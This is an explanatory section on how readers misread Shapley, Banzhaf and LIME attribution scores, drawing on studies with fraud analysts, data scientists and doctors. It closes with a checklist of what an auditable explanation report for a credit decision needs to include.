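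People who can better predict a model's output do not necessarily make better decisions. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Sérgio Jesus and colleagues gave professional fraud analysts real transactions in three forms: the data alone, the data with the model's score, and the data with the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. Adding an explanation to the score made them more accurate than the score without one, but still less accurate than the data alone.

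Experts can also trust explanations too much. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and another interpretability tool, then surveyed 197 more. Many took the charts as a sign that the model was sound, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, Hur and colleagues (2025) measured how much SHAP changes doctors' willingness to follow a model. They asked 63 doctors to decide how much blood to order before an operation, and then to reconsider after seeing a model's advice. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it), the doctors averaged about 0.5 with the advice alone, 0.6 with a SHAP chart, and 0.7 with the chart and a written clinical explanation. The written explanation added about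 as much as the chart. This measure does not distinguish good advice from bad, so the increases do not show that the doctors made better decisions.

None of these five studies showed anyone Banzhaf values. They would look like Shapley values on a bar chart, so I expect readers would make many of the same mistakes, and perhaps add up scores that don't have a meaningful total.

### What each score allows a reader to say

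Each method gives the front wheel in the photograph a different score. In the table, each correct sentence describes what the method computed, and each misreading is a false claim about the classifier.

| Score | Correct sentence | Common misreading | What the classifier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, 33.3 | "Of the 130 points between the grey image and this photograph, the front wheel's share is 33.3." | "Without the front wheel, the output would be 33.3 points lower." | The output would be 100 points lower. |
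| Banzhaf, 25 | "If a coin toss decides whether each other region is visible, showing the front wheel adds 25 points on average." | "The front wheel accounts for 25 of the 130 points." | The four Banzhaf values add up to 105, so they are not shares of 130. |
| LIME, 45.3 | "In a linear model fitted with a kernel width of 0.25, showing the front wheel adds 45.3 points." | "The classifier adds 45.3 points when it sees a front wheel." | It adds either 0 or 100 points, depending on the other regions. |

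A LIME coefficient is a slope, but readers can misread its scale. With the default settings for tables, a coefficient of 12 for an income between 35,000 and 50,000 means that the linear model's output is 12 points higher for incomes inside that range than outside it. It does not mean 12 points for each additional thousand.

Readers also need to know the units of the scores. Scores for many credit models are in log-odds, where equal scores can mean very different changes in probability. If a report converts each score into percentage points separately, the results may not add up to the total change in probability.

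Many readers want to know what would have happened if one fact had been different. None of the three scores reliably shows this, but running the model again with that fact changed does. A notice could read: "We compared your application with those of people we narrowly approved. Your use of existing credit was the largest part of the difference. If it had matched the average for that group and everything else had stayed the same, we would still have refused your application." The first two sentences report a Shapley value, and the third reports the result of a separate run of the model.

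### What another person needs to check the report

An applicant can't use a page of technical settings, but an auditor needs one. A report that someone else can check should include:

- the version of the model, the output explained and its units, including whether they are probabilities or log-odds
- the output for the full input and for the input with every feature removed, and any threshold for the decision
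- the features and groups, and whether the analyst scored each group as a unit or added up its columns' scores
- the removal rule, with the baseline or the rows used as replacements and the reason for choosing them
- the weighting: Shapley, Banzhaf, weighted Banzhaf with its value of p, or LIME with the record of its settings
- the algorithm and its version, the number of runs, the random seed and the spread of the scores over repeated runs
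- every score before rounding or cutting, with its sign
- the rule for selecting the reported features, including how it treats negative scores and ties
- the table that turns features into sentences
- any change in the reported features under another reasonable weighting or comparison group
- the results of any direct checks, such as correcting one factor at a time

The replacement rows may be real customers' records, so a lender might have to show them only to an auditor or summarize them.

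If the model has ten features or fewer, the analyst can also store its output for every subset of them. An auditor can use that file to recompute the Shapley values, the Banzhaf values and any weighted linear fit without access to the model, and check whether a different method would have changed what the applicant was told.
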